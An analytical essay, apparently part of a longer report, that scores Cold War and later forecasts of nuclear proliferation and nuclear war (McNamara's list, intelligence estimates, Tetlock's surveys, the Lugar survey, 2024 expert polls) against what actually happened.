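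The ratings of motivation were much better than the list of names. The memorandum covers nineteen candidates, including South Africa. A forecaster who gave each of the eight an even chance of getting the bomb within ten years, and the other eleven no chance, would have had an average Brier score of 0.105, the same as one who said that none of the nineteen would get it. Giving each of the eight a 90% chance instead would have scored 0.26.

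A forecaster who followed McNamara's columns on timing and motivation might have given China 90%, Israel 60%, West Germany 40% and everyone else 5%, which would have scored about 0.02. The exact percentages benefit from hindsight, but their order is McNamara's. Egypt is in the bottom group because McNamara thought it was more than ten years from a test, although he rated its motivation as highly as Israel's.

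### The other lists

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) collects most of the other lists that governments and scholars drew up during the Cold War. Several come from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the joint written judgements of the US intelligence agencies. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) adds detail from texts that the CIA had by then released more fully. Analysts at first wrote of the "fourth country" problem. After France became the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, they wrote of the "Nth country" because nobody knew how many there would be.

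The table below counts a state as a false alarm if forecasters listed it and it has never built the bomb. This is fair only where they predicted that the state would decide to build it, so the second column separates those predictions from claims that a state merely could.

| List and period | What the forecasters listed | Hits in the period | Later hits | False alarms | Misses in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
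| NIE 1957, ten years | Mainly ability: five leading candidates | France | None | Canada, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | China, Israel |
| NIE 1960, up to eight years | Ability, with dates: three leading candidates | China | None | Sweden, West Germany | Unknown, because the CIA removed the passages on Israel |
| NPA 1960, five years | Ability: twelve states | China, France | India | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | None |
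| Beaton and Maddox 1962, no deadline | Ability and political mood, separately: two of ten states in a "nuclear" mood | China | None | West Germany | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| McNamara 1963, ten years | States that might get the bomb: eight | China, Israel | India, South Africa | Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | None |
| NIE 1966, ten years | Decision or desire: five leading candidates | India, Israel | Pakistan, South Africa | Egypt | None |
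| Beaton 1966, 1975 to 1985 | States that could join: eight | South Africa | Pakistan | Canada, Egypt, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | None |
| Beaton 1966, by 1995 | States that could join: sixteen more | None | None | All sixteen | None |
| CIA 1975, no deadline | Ability and incentive: ten states | Pakistan, South Africa | None | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | North Korea |

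The 1966 estimate is the most accurate of these. Its analysts saw India and Israel as the only serious contenders for the near future, and named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the states most likely to want the bomb within a decade. Of these five, all but Egypt eventually built it. The analysts also mentioned Australia, Indonesia, Switzerland and Taiwan as lesser possibilities, and none of them built it.

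Leonard Beaton's 1966 forecast is the worst. Beaton, a British defence writer, had argued in 1962 with John Maddox that the right incentives could hold the number down. After China's test, he thought that eight states could join between 1975 and 1985 and that there could be 32 nuclear-armed states by 1995. His totals imply eight states in 1975, sixteen in 1985 and 32 in 1995, doubling every ten years. There were actually seven in 1975, eight in 1985, and seven or eight in 1995, depending on whether one counts Pakistan before its first test. Yusuf calls the forecast "little more than conjecture", which seems fair, although Beaton did acknowledge that arms control might change the outcome.

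The best single forecast of the period was about the total, so it is not in the table. In June 1963, three months after Kennedy's press conference, the intelligence agencies wrote that "there will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons over the next 10 years". They thought that eight states besides France could afford to build a working nuclear force in that time, but that probably only China had started a weapons programme. Two states got the bomb over the next ten years, so the forecast was right.

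Yusuf reports that this estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. Lavoy, working from a text with the names blacked out, presumes that its eight states were the same as McNamara's. The fuller text that the National Security Archive published shows that the eight came mostly from an earlier estimate from 1961, with Italy added. The analysts' conclusion was also much calmer than the President's, but the estimate was secret and the public heard only Kennedy's numbers.

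### Ability and intent

The main error in these lists was to assume that any state able to build the bomb would build it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in March 1960 that no country had so far resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. This was probably already untrue, because Canada had not built a bomb, although Beaton and Maddox judged that it had been able to since 1957.

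The NPA study shows how badly industrial and technical ability alone can predict which states will get the bomb. Yusuf notes that it was the only forecast in his survey published with an explanation of its method. The study rated each country on measures of industry and technology, and sorted 26 states into three groups. Belgium and Switzerland were in the top group. None of the groups included Israel, which had its first devices about seven years later.

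Many analysts at the time knew that a state able to build the bomb would not necessarily do so. In 1960 the intelligence agencies named seven states, among them Italy, Norway and Australia, that would be able to build it but showed no interest in doing so. They also estimated seven to eight years for Sweden and six to eight for West Germany, but thought neither was likely to start a programme unless circumstances changed. Sweden and West Germany count as false alarms only if those dates are read as predictions. The Black Vault's *Cold War Nuclear Assessment Re-Released With Fewer Redactions After Five-Year Review* describes a Cold War estimate, re-released by the government in 2026, whose analysts also listed the able states but gave more weight to political and security considerations. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, made the point most directly in *A Way of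 Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), where he called the decision to build the bomb a "complex politico-military calculus" and told his colleagues to study what affected it in each capital.

Some of the confusion therefore arose when the numbers moved from secret papers to public speeches. McNamara rated each state's motivation, but Yusuf points out that Kennedy gave no hint of those ratings when he spoke to the press. Yusuf believes this omission increased the alarm among independent experts, who in his view were generally more pessimistic than the agencies.

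But the analysts also made mistakes when they did try to judge intent. In 1957 they gave Japan an even chance of getting the bomb. That year, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that France, Sweden and West Germany would all have nuclear weapons within ten years, but only France did. Sweden was a reasonable guess, since its armed forces wanted the bomb and ran a secret research programme. But when the agencies again called a Swedish bomb likely in 1958, the economics counsellor at the American embassy in Stockholm objected that they were exaggerating. The ambassador seems to have agreed with him, while the army attaché sided with the agencies.

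In October 1964, days after China's test, US intelligence agencies put the chance that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons "within the next few years" at better than even. India first tested a nuclear device almost ten years later. In the same estimate, the agencies correctly judged that Japan and West Germany were unlikely to build the bomb. They expected opposition at home to deter Japan, and public opinion and agreements with allies to deter West Germany, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*.

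By 1985 the government's own analysts had reached a similar conclusion. In a memorandum that Lavoy quotes, they wrote that the incentives to build the bomb "have not been as strong as once thought" among decision-makers in the developing world, and that almost every change in those incentives over the previous ten years had made the bomb less attractive. But they had also begun to define proliferation more broadly. In the 1960s, Lavoy writes, it meant the development of weapons, but by the 1980s it also meant the spread of materials and plants that might contribute to a weapon. Under the broader definition, a forecast that proliferation would continue could come true even if no new state got the bomb.

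### The chain reaction

Forecasters also tended to assume that each new nuclear-armed state would drive its rivals to get the bomb too. After China's test, President Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary. Its January 1965 report contains one of the earliest warnings of a proliferation "chain reaction", according to *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011). The committee did not think the process inevitable, and wrote that a major American effort "has promise of success in halting or retarding" it. A year later, the intelligence agencies discussed a "Snowball Effect".

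The idea grew after India's test in 1974. In 1977, according to Yusuf, two American analysts, Lewis Dunn and William Overholt, drew up five possible chains. One ran from India through Pakistan and the Middle East and perhaps on to Brazil and Argentina. Another linked Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Together, the chains include twenty different states that did not have the bomb at the time. Of these, only Pakistan has built it since. None of the chains includes North Korea or South Africa, which was about two years from its first device.

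The theory does fit one real sequence. China's test strengthened the case for an Indian bomb, and India's programme led to Pakistan's. American analysts foresaw both steps. In 1961 they wrote that a Chinese test would greatly strengthen the demand for a bomb in India, and in 1965 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted that Pakistan would follow India and ask China for help. But the steps came slowly, with India testing ten years after China and Pakistan probably needing more than another ten years before it could assemble a bomb. The analysts had also thought a Chinese test might push Japan into building a bomb, but Japan did not build one.

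Pelopidas, a French political scientist, uses Egypt to test the theory that a rival's bomb produces a bomb in reply. Egypt started a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when it had stronger conventional forces than Israel and little was known about Israel's nuclear work. By the early 1970s, it had lost a war to Israel, knew much more about the Israeli programme, and had no reliable promise of Soviet nuclear protection. If the theory were right, Egypt should have been trying harder than ever to build a bomb, but it gave up.

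Egypt's case is strong evidence against an automatic chain reaction, but weaker evidence of what Egypt wanted. Lavoy reports that President Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons and that both refused. In 1966 the intelligence agencies thought Egypt could not get the bomb without substantial outside help. Pelopidas replies that Egypt had the best scientists in the Arab world and at least as many resources as Israel or Pakistan had when they began. Even so, Egypt seems to have reacted to Israel much as the theory predicts for several years, and then to have found the bomb too difficult or too costly.

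### Forecasts that were too low

Some forecasts were too reassuring. In 1946 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Two years later it gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated those dates in a report issued in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The test came almost four years before the date they thought most probable.

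The agencies were also slow to recognize the progress of several other states. In 1957 they did not know that France had already made the basic decisions to become a nuclear power, and France tested its first bomb less than three years later. They also believed that China and Israel would need major foreign help to make a single weapon within ten years. Both got help, China from the Soviet Union and Israel from France, and both built one in that time.

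The forecasts for China then improved and got worse again. In 1960 the agencies correctly expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 they thought it might slip by several years, because the Soviet Union had cut back its help. They also expected China to use plutonium and thought it would not have enough highly enriched uranium until 1966 at the earliest, but China's first bomb used uranium.

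The agencies were more confused about Israel. In their June 1963 estimate, they wrote that Israel would try to make a nuclear weapon within several years "unless deterred by outside pressure" (quoted by the Wilson Center). In their October 1964 estimate, they thought Israel's leaders had "probably" not yet decided to build one, a judgement that the National Security Archive (2012) calls mistaken. Six weeks later, the CIA told the Gilpatric committee that Israel had probably decided against the bomb. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel had a usable weapon by May 1967.

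In 1963, American analysts expected India to conduct its first nuclear test in 1967 or 1968, but it did so in 1974. Yusuf writes that nobody forecast India's decision to test again and declare itself a nuclear power in 1998. The 1998 tests did not add to the number of nuclear-armed states, since India already counted as one.

The errors suggest that forecasters were too slow to expect the bomb from governments that had secretly decided to build it, such as the Soviet Union, France and Israel, and too ready to expect it from governments that were merely able to build it, such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany. South Africa also fits, since the agencies saw in 1966 that it might want the bomb but doubted that it could build one alone. Both mistakes come from how hard it is to see intentions. An analyst can count reactors and engineers, but a government that wants the bomb usually hides the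 fact, and one that does not want it has no easy way to prove that.

### Yusuf's conclusions

Yusuf finds that forecasts of the spread of the bomb were far too pessimistic overall. He writes that forecasters listed the states that later built it but usually got the dates wrong, and that most of the other states they listed never came close. If every state that was once a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when he wrote in 2009. He considers the forecasts for Sweden, Japan and West Germany the clearest errors, because forecasters had at some point treated a bomb in each country as inevitable.

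He also finds that a few shocks made the pessimism worse. After China's test in 1964, forecasters turned from Europe to the developing world, where they came to assume that a chain reaction of proliferation was likely, though they had hardly mentioned one when the candidates were European. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten states with both the means and the incentive to build nuclear explosives, and its analyst saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation". The third shock was the exposure in 2003 of the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology.

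Yusuf's evidence is better than a collection of warnings picked afterwards for sounding alarming, because the intelligence agencies wrote their estimates more or less every year, whether the news was good or bad. His survey also includes optimists such as Beaton and Maddox. It is limited to American documents and writing in English, and the CIA had censored some of the estimates he used.

Some of his general claims are too broad. He writes that no forecaster disagreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, but the agencies came close to disagreeing in their flat statement of June 1963. He also claims that no European state that stayed without the bomb ever began a weapons programme, but Sweden did.

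Forecasters named most of the states that later built the bomb, but this is also less impressive than it sounds, because they named most of the world's industrial countries and many others. The lists in the table above, together with the lesser candidates that their makers mentioned, include 36 states. Six of those states later built the bomb. North Korea also built it, but is on none of the lists.

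### Pelopidas and the "proliferation paradigm"

Yusuf blames poor methods and sudden shocks, but Pelopidas thinks the experts had a mistaken picture of history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm". This is the belief that the number of nuclear-armed states naturally rises and that policy can only slow the increase. He finds it among people who agree on little else. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist who thought more nuclear-armed states would make the world safer, expected their number to rise steadily, as did many people who wanted to abolish the weapons.

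Pelopidas traces much of this to the word "proliferation" itself, which Albert Wohlstetter brought into the nuclear debate in 1961. In biology, it describes cells that multiply by dividing. He argues that the word makes the spread of the bomb seem automatic, as if weapons produced more weapons, and leaves out the governments that have to decide whether to build them. In his view, it also suggests a disease, which leads experts to look for ways to contain the bomb and pay less attention to why a government might want it or lose interest in it.

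His account explains well why experts remember the unpleasant surprises, such as India's tests, and forget the pleasant ones, which he thinks were far more numerous. It also explains why people who expect the number of nuclear states to rise can assume that missing weapons have been hidden. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its bombs, American intelligence stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. When the United States found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, many experts wondered at first whether Iraq had moved them to Syria or buried them.

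The word "proliferation" may have helped to sustain the belief that the bomb would keep spreading, but it can't have created that belief. In 1957, four years before Wohlstetter used the word, the intelligence agencies were already nearly certain that more and more countries would get the bomb. In 1963 they used "proliferation" in the title of an estimate that predicted little of it.

Pelopidas also argues that 1991 to 1998 was a golden age in which the number of nuclear-armed states fell from ten to six, or from eleven to seven if India is counted. Most of that fall comes from counting Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where Moscow controlled the launch of the Soviet warheads. Without them, the number still fell by one, when South Africa gave up its bombs, although the paradigm would predict a rise.

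Pelopidas's other figures are more useful to a forecaster. On the widest count he could find, 39 states, about a fifth of the members of the United Nations, had engaged in nuclear activities that might have led towards a weapon. Ten of them, about one in four, built the bomb, and 28 stopped. Projects took longer and failed more often as time went on, even though the technology was spreading. But Pelopidas describes the 28 as states that gave up an ambition to have the bomb, while the count of 39 includes states whether or not they had ever decided to pursue one. He blurs ability and intent, much as the forecasters did. The success rate among governments that set out to build the bomb was probably higher than one in four.

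## What surveys of experts predicted

The famous predictions of war are individual forecasts that later writers picked out, so they cannot show whether most experts in the field were as pessimistic. Surveys of whole groups of experts are a better guide.

### Groups of experts from 1978 to 1985

In May 1978 Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, brought about thirty experts from ten countries to Toronto to assess the chance of a nuclear war by 2000. The headline in New Zealand's The Press, *Experts agree chances are high of nuclear war* (1978), went well beyond what the experts had said. According to the article, they agreed that there was a "serious danger". McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, spoke of a "small chance" of nuclear war, which he called a very big problem. Georgy Arbatov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences,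 the gloomiest speaker, said that without serious arms control the world could soon be in "a very difficult situation", which is conditional and not quite a forecast of war.

A danger can be serious because it is likely or because its result would be terrible, and Bundy clearly meant the second. The claim the experts agreed on in Toronto is as consistent with a probability of 2% as with one of 40%, so nobody can score it.

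Two years later *Next*, a new American magazine, polled 32 experts on nuclear weapons and military affairs. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer similar questions at least twice, usually seeing a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the experts thought the likelihood of a nuclear war over the next five years was "statistically small, but growing". They expected the danger to increase between 1985 and 1989, and thought it could double in the 1990s because more than twice as many states would have the bomb by then. They considered a nuclear war between Israel and the Arab states almost two and a half times as likely as one between the superpowers.

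The experts also expected eight more states to have nuclear weapons within ten years: Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Israel and South Africa almost certainly had them already. Of the other six, only Pakistan came close. If the experts gave each of the six a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.68 if Pakistan counts as a success and 0.81 if it doesn't. They would have scored 0.25 by giving each state a 50% chance.

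This list was still more sensible than most of those from the 1960s, because Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan had all worked towards a bomb at some point, unlike several of the states on the earlier lists. But the experts' overestimate of how many states would get the bomb also undermined their forecast of war. They expected more danger in the 1990s because eight new nuclear powers would have more than doubled the 1980 total of six openly acknowledged ones (counting India), but the number never doubled.

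In March 1985, the Center for Strategic and International Studies at Georgetown University published *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the consensus of a diverse group of national security experts from inside and outside government. According to NZPA-Reuter's *War risk not high, says report*, they judged the risk of direct armed conflict between the superpowers to be "not much greater" than for most of the previous forty years, and substantially lower than in several past crises. They thought the probability of nuclear war in Europe was low but warned against assuming that deterrence would always work.

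None of these three groups said that nuclear war was likely. This is some evidence that Morgenthau and the other famous pessimists were not typical, at least by the late 1970s. The evidence is limited because joint statements and Delphi polls tend to hide the most extreme opinions in a group. It also provides little information about the years around 1960, when Snow and Kahn made their predictions.

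None of the three accounts includes a probability of war either. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists four earlier projects in which experts did give probabilities. Williams and colleagues write that the oldest, by Tetlock and colleagues, covered nuclear war in both 1988 and 1997, but Tetlock and colleagues report that they asked about war only in 1997. The list therefore contains no expert probability of nuclear war from the Cold War.

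### What the public thought

Psychologists asked ordinary Americans during the Cold War how likely nuclear war was. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies, mostly surveys. In the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third on average, and people in Chicago put it at one-half. The average American thought such a war fairly unlikely within ten years.

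These answers are more consistent than they may seem. For someone with forty years left to live, a one-third chance of war in that time implies a risk of about 1% a year and about 10% over ten years. A one-half chance implies about 1.7% a year and 16% over ten years. Both ten-year figures could reasonably count as "fairly unlikely".

Americans were somewhat more pessimistic in the early 1950s, when the average person put the chance of another world war at 50/50 and most people thought it would be nuclear. But Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed little in four decades and differed little by age, sex, education or political outlook. The main change was that more people doubted they would survive. About 40% rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did so by the early 1980s.

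The typical citizen was therefore much less certain of war than Snow or Morgenthau. Many people may have been sure of war and many others may have dismissed it, but with an average of one-third or one-half, most could not have regarded it as certain.

### The proliferation forecasts of 1988 and 1997

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, collected the best set of scored forecasts of proliferation. He questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, promised them anonymity, and could not score the last forecasts until 2022. In the first round, four of the 13 said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In the second, 11 of the 34 rated themselves as specialists, on a scale that reserved the top two ratings for people who had written on the subject. The rest were well-educated generalists, some of them experts on other questions in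 world politics.

Each forecaster gave the probability that a candidate would become a declared nuclear power, with a test to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 21 candidates in each round were 20 states and "any sub-national actor/terrorist group". Tetlock and colleagues chose states that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb. The 1988 list ran from Pakistan and North Korea to Sweden, Nigeria and Vietnam. For 1997 they replaced India and Israel with Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

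India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers within 25 years of the first round, and Pakistan and North Korea within 25 years of the second, which gives the base rate of 12%. This rate depends heavily on which countries are on the list. If the researchers had asked about every country in the world, it would have been closer to 1%, and a forecaster could have earned an excellent score by ruling out unlikely candidates such as Fiji and Iceland.

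| Horizon | Share that came true | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, generalists | Brier score for always saying 0% | Average overestimate, specialists | Average overestimate, generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −1 point | 0 points |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 4 points | 6 points |
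| All | 8% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 1 point | 3 points |

Over 10 and 25 years, both groups did better than always predicting that nothing would happen, and the specialists did much better. Most of their lead over the generalists came from refinement, the ability to tell the states that would declare a bomb from those that would not. On the 25-year questions, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that did not. Generalists gave 52% and 13%.

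Both groups overestimated proliferation at 25 years, but not by much. The specialists gave the 21 candidates an average chance of about 16%, which amounts to 3.4 new declared nuclear powers. The generalists' average of 18% amounts to 3.8. The actual number was three after the first round and two after the second. Kennedy's numbers were much further off, but the later forecasters had already watched the bomb spread slowly for decades, and they judged the candidates one at a time.

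Tetlock and colleagues also counted false alarms, meaning forecasts above 50% for events that did not happen. The specialists made 66 forecasts above 50%, of which 15 (23%) were false alarms. The generalists made 83, of which 37 (45%) were false alarms. A well-calibrated group would have been wrong at most 40% of the time, because people could answer only in steps of ten points, so every forecast above 50% was at least 60%.

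The specialists avoided false alarms even though about 8% of their forecasts were above 50%, compared with 5% of the generalists'. They also missed events less often. When specialists gave a chance below 50%, the event happened 2% of the time, compared with 4% for the generalists.

The better forecasters distinguished between a state's ability to build a bomb and its intent to do so, which many forecasters of the 1960s had failed to do. One respondent wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and worried mainly about South Asia and North Korea. This person thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues believe that most of the specialists reasoned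 this way and most of the generalists did not.

Generalists overestimated more than specialists did. The researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate, because a frightening forecast makes a specialist's subject look important. In 1997 the forecasters also judged whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession, but on this question their probabilities were too low on average. Specialists in that subject were no more accurate than anyone else, with a Brier score of 0.097 against 0.092.

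The specialists kept their lead on the proliferation questions when the researchers looked only at the hard cases, so it did not depend on arguably easy ones such as Sweden. They also kept it when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had got the bomb, the only alternative history that people consulted in 2022 found moderately plausible.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were small, and some of the 1988 questions had answers from only three specialists. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. The scale had no value between 0 and 10%, and forecasters were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. If a typical zero stood for 2%, the average forecast was about a percentage point higher than recorded, and the overestimates were correspondingly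 larger.

Another weakness is that all five successes come from three countries, since Pakistan and North Korea each count twice. The statistical test behind the specialists' lead treats 126 combinations of candidate, round and horizon as separate cases, but they overlap heavily. A person who was right about North Korea over ten years was probably right about it over 25. The specialists did better, but the evidence for a lasting skill is weaker than the test suggests.

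### The war forecasts of 1997

The 34 forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists' average | Generalists' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in the first 25 years, so the specialists have a better Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions combined (0.01 compared with 0.06). But a single outcome is not evidence of greater skill, and a war would have reversed the ranking.

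The specialists' figures are consistent with each other. Three of the four imply an annual risk of about 0.5%, and the 50-year figure implies about 0.7%. The generalists' figures imply 1.4% a year over the first decade but only 0.5% over the century. If the generalists had expected a steady 13% per decade, their 25-year figure should have been about 29%. Either they expected the world to become safer or, more probably, they did not add up the risk over time.

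The averages also look more precise than the answers behind them, because specialists had no option between 0 and 10%. The average and spread that Tetlock and colleagues report for ten years are consistent with about half the specialists answering 0 and half answering 10%.

Specialists and generalists had similar views of the Cold War. On average, both groups said the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war about twice, on a scale that stopped at "3 or more times". People who reported more close calls, and those who thought deterrence was fragile, gave higher probabilities of a future war. But in these 1997 forecasts, a person's view of proliferation was almost unrelated to their view of war. This is odd, because Snow and the experts in *Next* had assumed that more nuclear-armed states would mean a greater danger of war. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that only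 people who think deterrence is fragile may worry about both, but they had too few forecasters to check.

These people answered six years after the Soviet Union had broken up, so their forecasts can't settle what experts thought in 1960 or 1983.

### The Lugar survey of 2005

A later survey was much more alarming. Richard Lugar, an American senator who had helped set up a programme to secure and destroy the weapons of the former Soviet Union, sent questions to 132 experts in late 2004 and early 2005. He received 85 replies from former defence secretaries, intelligence chiefs, diplomats, scientists and scholars. Lugar (2005) published the results in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* and warned that they were not a scientific poll.

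The best-known result is a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", though some writers have taken the result to mean an attack on the United States. The figure is the average (29.2%) of 79 widely scattered answers, and the median was 20%. For an attack within five years, the average was 16.4% and the median 10%.

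No such attack took place by 2015. A forecast of 29.2% has a Brier score of 0.085 and a log score of 0.35, and a forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22. These scores are not terrible. Of the 79 people, one gave a probability of 0% and four gave 100%. Those four each have a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. They were as confident as Snow had been, but they made up only 5% of the group.

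At least 13 people gave an answer between 50% and 59%, while only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Most of them probably said exactly 50%, which people often use to mean that they have no idea. If so, their answers raised the average without expressing a belief that war was as likely as not.

The forecasts of proliferation were much worse.

| Period from 2005 | Median forecast of new nuclear-armed states | Average forecast | Actual number |
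|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 years | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 20 years | 6 | 7.5 | 1 |

The one new state was North Korea, and anyone who thought in 2005 that it already had a working bomb should have answered zero. Only eight of 77 experts expected fewer than two new nuclear-armed states in ten years, and only three of 63 expected fewer than two in twenty. Nearly all of them overestimated, and it is harder to attribute this error to luck than it is to attribute the absence of an attack to luck. If new nuclear-armed states appeared independently of each other at an average of six in twenty years, the chance of seeing no more than one would be below 2%. The chance would be somewhat higher if states got the bomb in clusters, as people who believe in a chain reaction would expect.

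Lugar's experts overestimated the ten-year number fourfold, while the specialists of 1988 and 1997 had been about right over ten years and a third too high over 25. One likely reason is that Lugar asked for a total. Someone who has to give separate probabilities for Egypt, Turkey and Brazil has to recognize that each is unlikely, while someone who gives only a total can imagine a general trend. The survey also came soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear network, which probably raised the numbers. The choice of experts may have raised them too, since Lugar was campaigning for more work against proliferation, and none of those he asked thought their country was spending too much on it.

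Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) examined the survey in detail for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They point out that almost everyone answered almost every question, although nobody was an expert on all of them. They also note that none of the attacks in the survey has occurred. Besides nuclear attack, respondents estimated the ten-year probability of a major biological attack by terrorists (32.6% on average), a major chemical attack by terrorists (30.5%), and an attack with a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives (39.8%).

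They go too far in concluding that the experts were poor predictors and that the vast majority should have given probabilities below 10%, because they treat the outcome as if it revealed the right probability. If the four kinds of attack were independent and the averages were exactly right, the chance of seeing none of them in ten years would still have been 20%. The attacks are not independent, as Lugar himself wrote, and he put the combined ten-year risk at "as much as 70%", which still leaves a 30% chance of no attack. In an illustrative calculation, Booker and colleagues combined the experts' answers with the years that had passed without an attack, and the average ten-year forecast for a nuclear attack fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

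Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) have stronger evidence about how people used the survey. Of the 119 documents they found that cited it, 105 either did not criticise its methods or results, or raised doubts but used the numbers anyway. Their appendix reproduces many of the passages. In one, from a 2005 paper, Edieal Pinker changed an attack "somewhere in the world" to an attack "on the United States". The Bellona Foundation, a Norwegian environmental group, announced a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within ten years, though the 70% was Lugar's figure for all four kinds of attack together. Both changes made the experts seem more alarmed than they were.

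Some critics of the survey argued that people who are unusually worried about threats are more likely to become security experts. This may well be true of Lugar's group, but it cannot fully explain experts' views, since the proliferation specialists in Tetlock's study were less alarmed and more accurate than the generalists.

### Surveys since 2015

In more recent surveys, researchers have mostly asked about very large nuclear wars. In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, polled 50 national security experts on the chance that, within 25 years, a nuclear conflict would kill more people than the Second World War did. Williams and colleagues give the result as both 5% and 6.8%, probably because one is the median and the other the average. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 12 experts on catastrophic risks gave a median chance of 3.4% that nuclear weapons would kill at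 least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Between March and August 2024, Williams and colleagues carried out what they describe as the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk. They questioned 110 experts, who generally had at least five years of relevant experience, and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of the American public.

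| Survey | Event | Period | Estimate | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, specialists in 1997 | Use of a nuclear weapon in combat | 25 years | 11% (average) | 0.5% |
| Tetlock and colleagues, generalists in 1997 | Use of a nuclear weapon in combat | 25 years | 18% (average) | 0.8% |
| Lugar, experts in 2005 | Nuclear explosion in an attack | 10 years | 20% (median) | 2.2% |
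| Tournament of 2022, experts | A tenth of humanity killed | To 2050 | 3.4% (median) | 0.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts in 2024 | More than 10 million people killed | To 2045 | 5% (median) | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters in 2024 | More than 10 million people killed | To 2045 | 1% (median) | 0.05% |

The surveys asked about different events, so the lower figures at the bottom of the table do not mean that experts have become less worried. A single bomb on a military base would count as nuclear use in the 1997 survey but would kill far fewer than 10 million people. Only the first three rows are roughly comparable. Among these, Lugar's experts are the outliers, with an estimate of annual risk more than four times that of the 1997 specialists.

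None of these surveys found that the typical expert thought nuclear war more likely than not in the next few decades. People who called war certain within ten years were therefore far from typical of surveyed experts. But these surveys, too, were all done after the Cold War, and an expert who gives a 5% chance of 10 million deaths is still describing a serious risk.

The 2024 participants worked much more carefully than those of 1988 and 1997. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The sample was still far from random. The researchers wrote to 514 experts directly and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 qualified and 110 finished the first questionnaire. Few of them came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

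The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters is hard to judge. Superforecasters have shown their skill mainly on questions that resolve within six months, and nobody knows how well it carries over to a war that may not happen for twenty years. Williams and colleagues therefore added questions with earlier deadlines. The median expert gave a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030 and a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by then. The median expert expected the first to raise the risk of catastrophe by half and the second to double it. The outcomes will show fairly soon whether the experts of 2024 overestimated proliferation, as earlier groups tended to.

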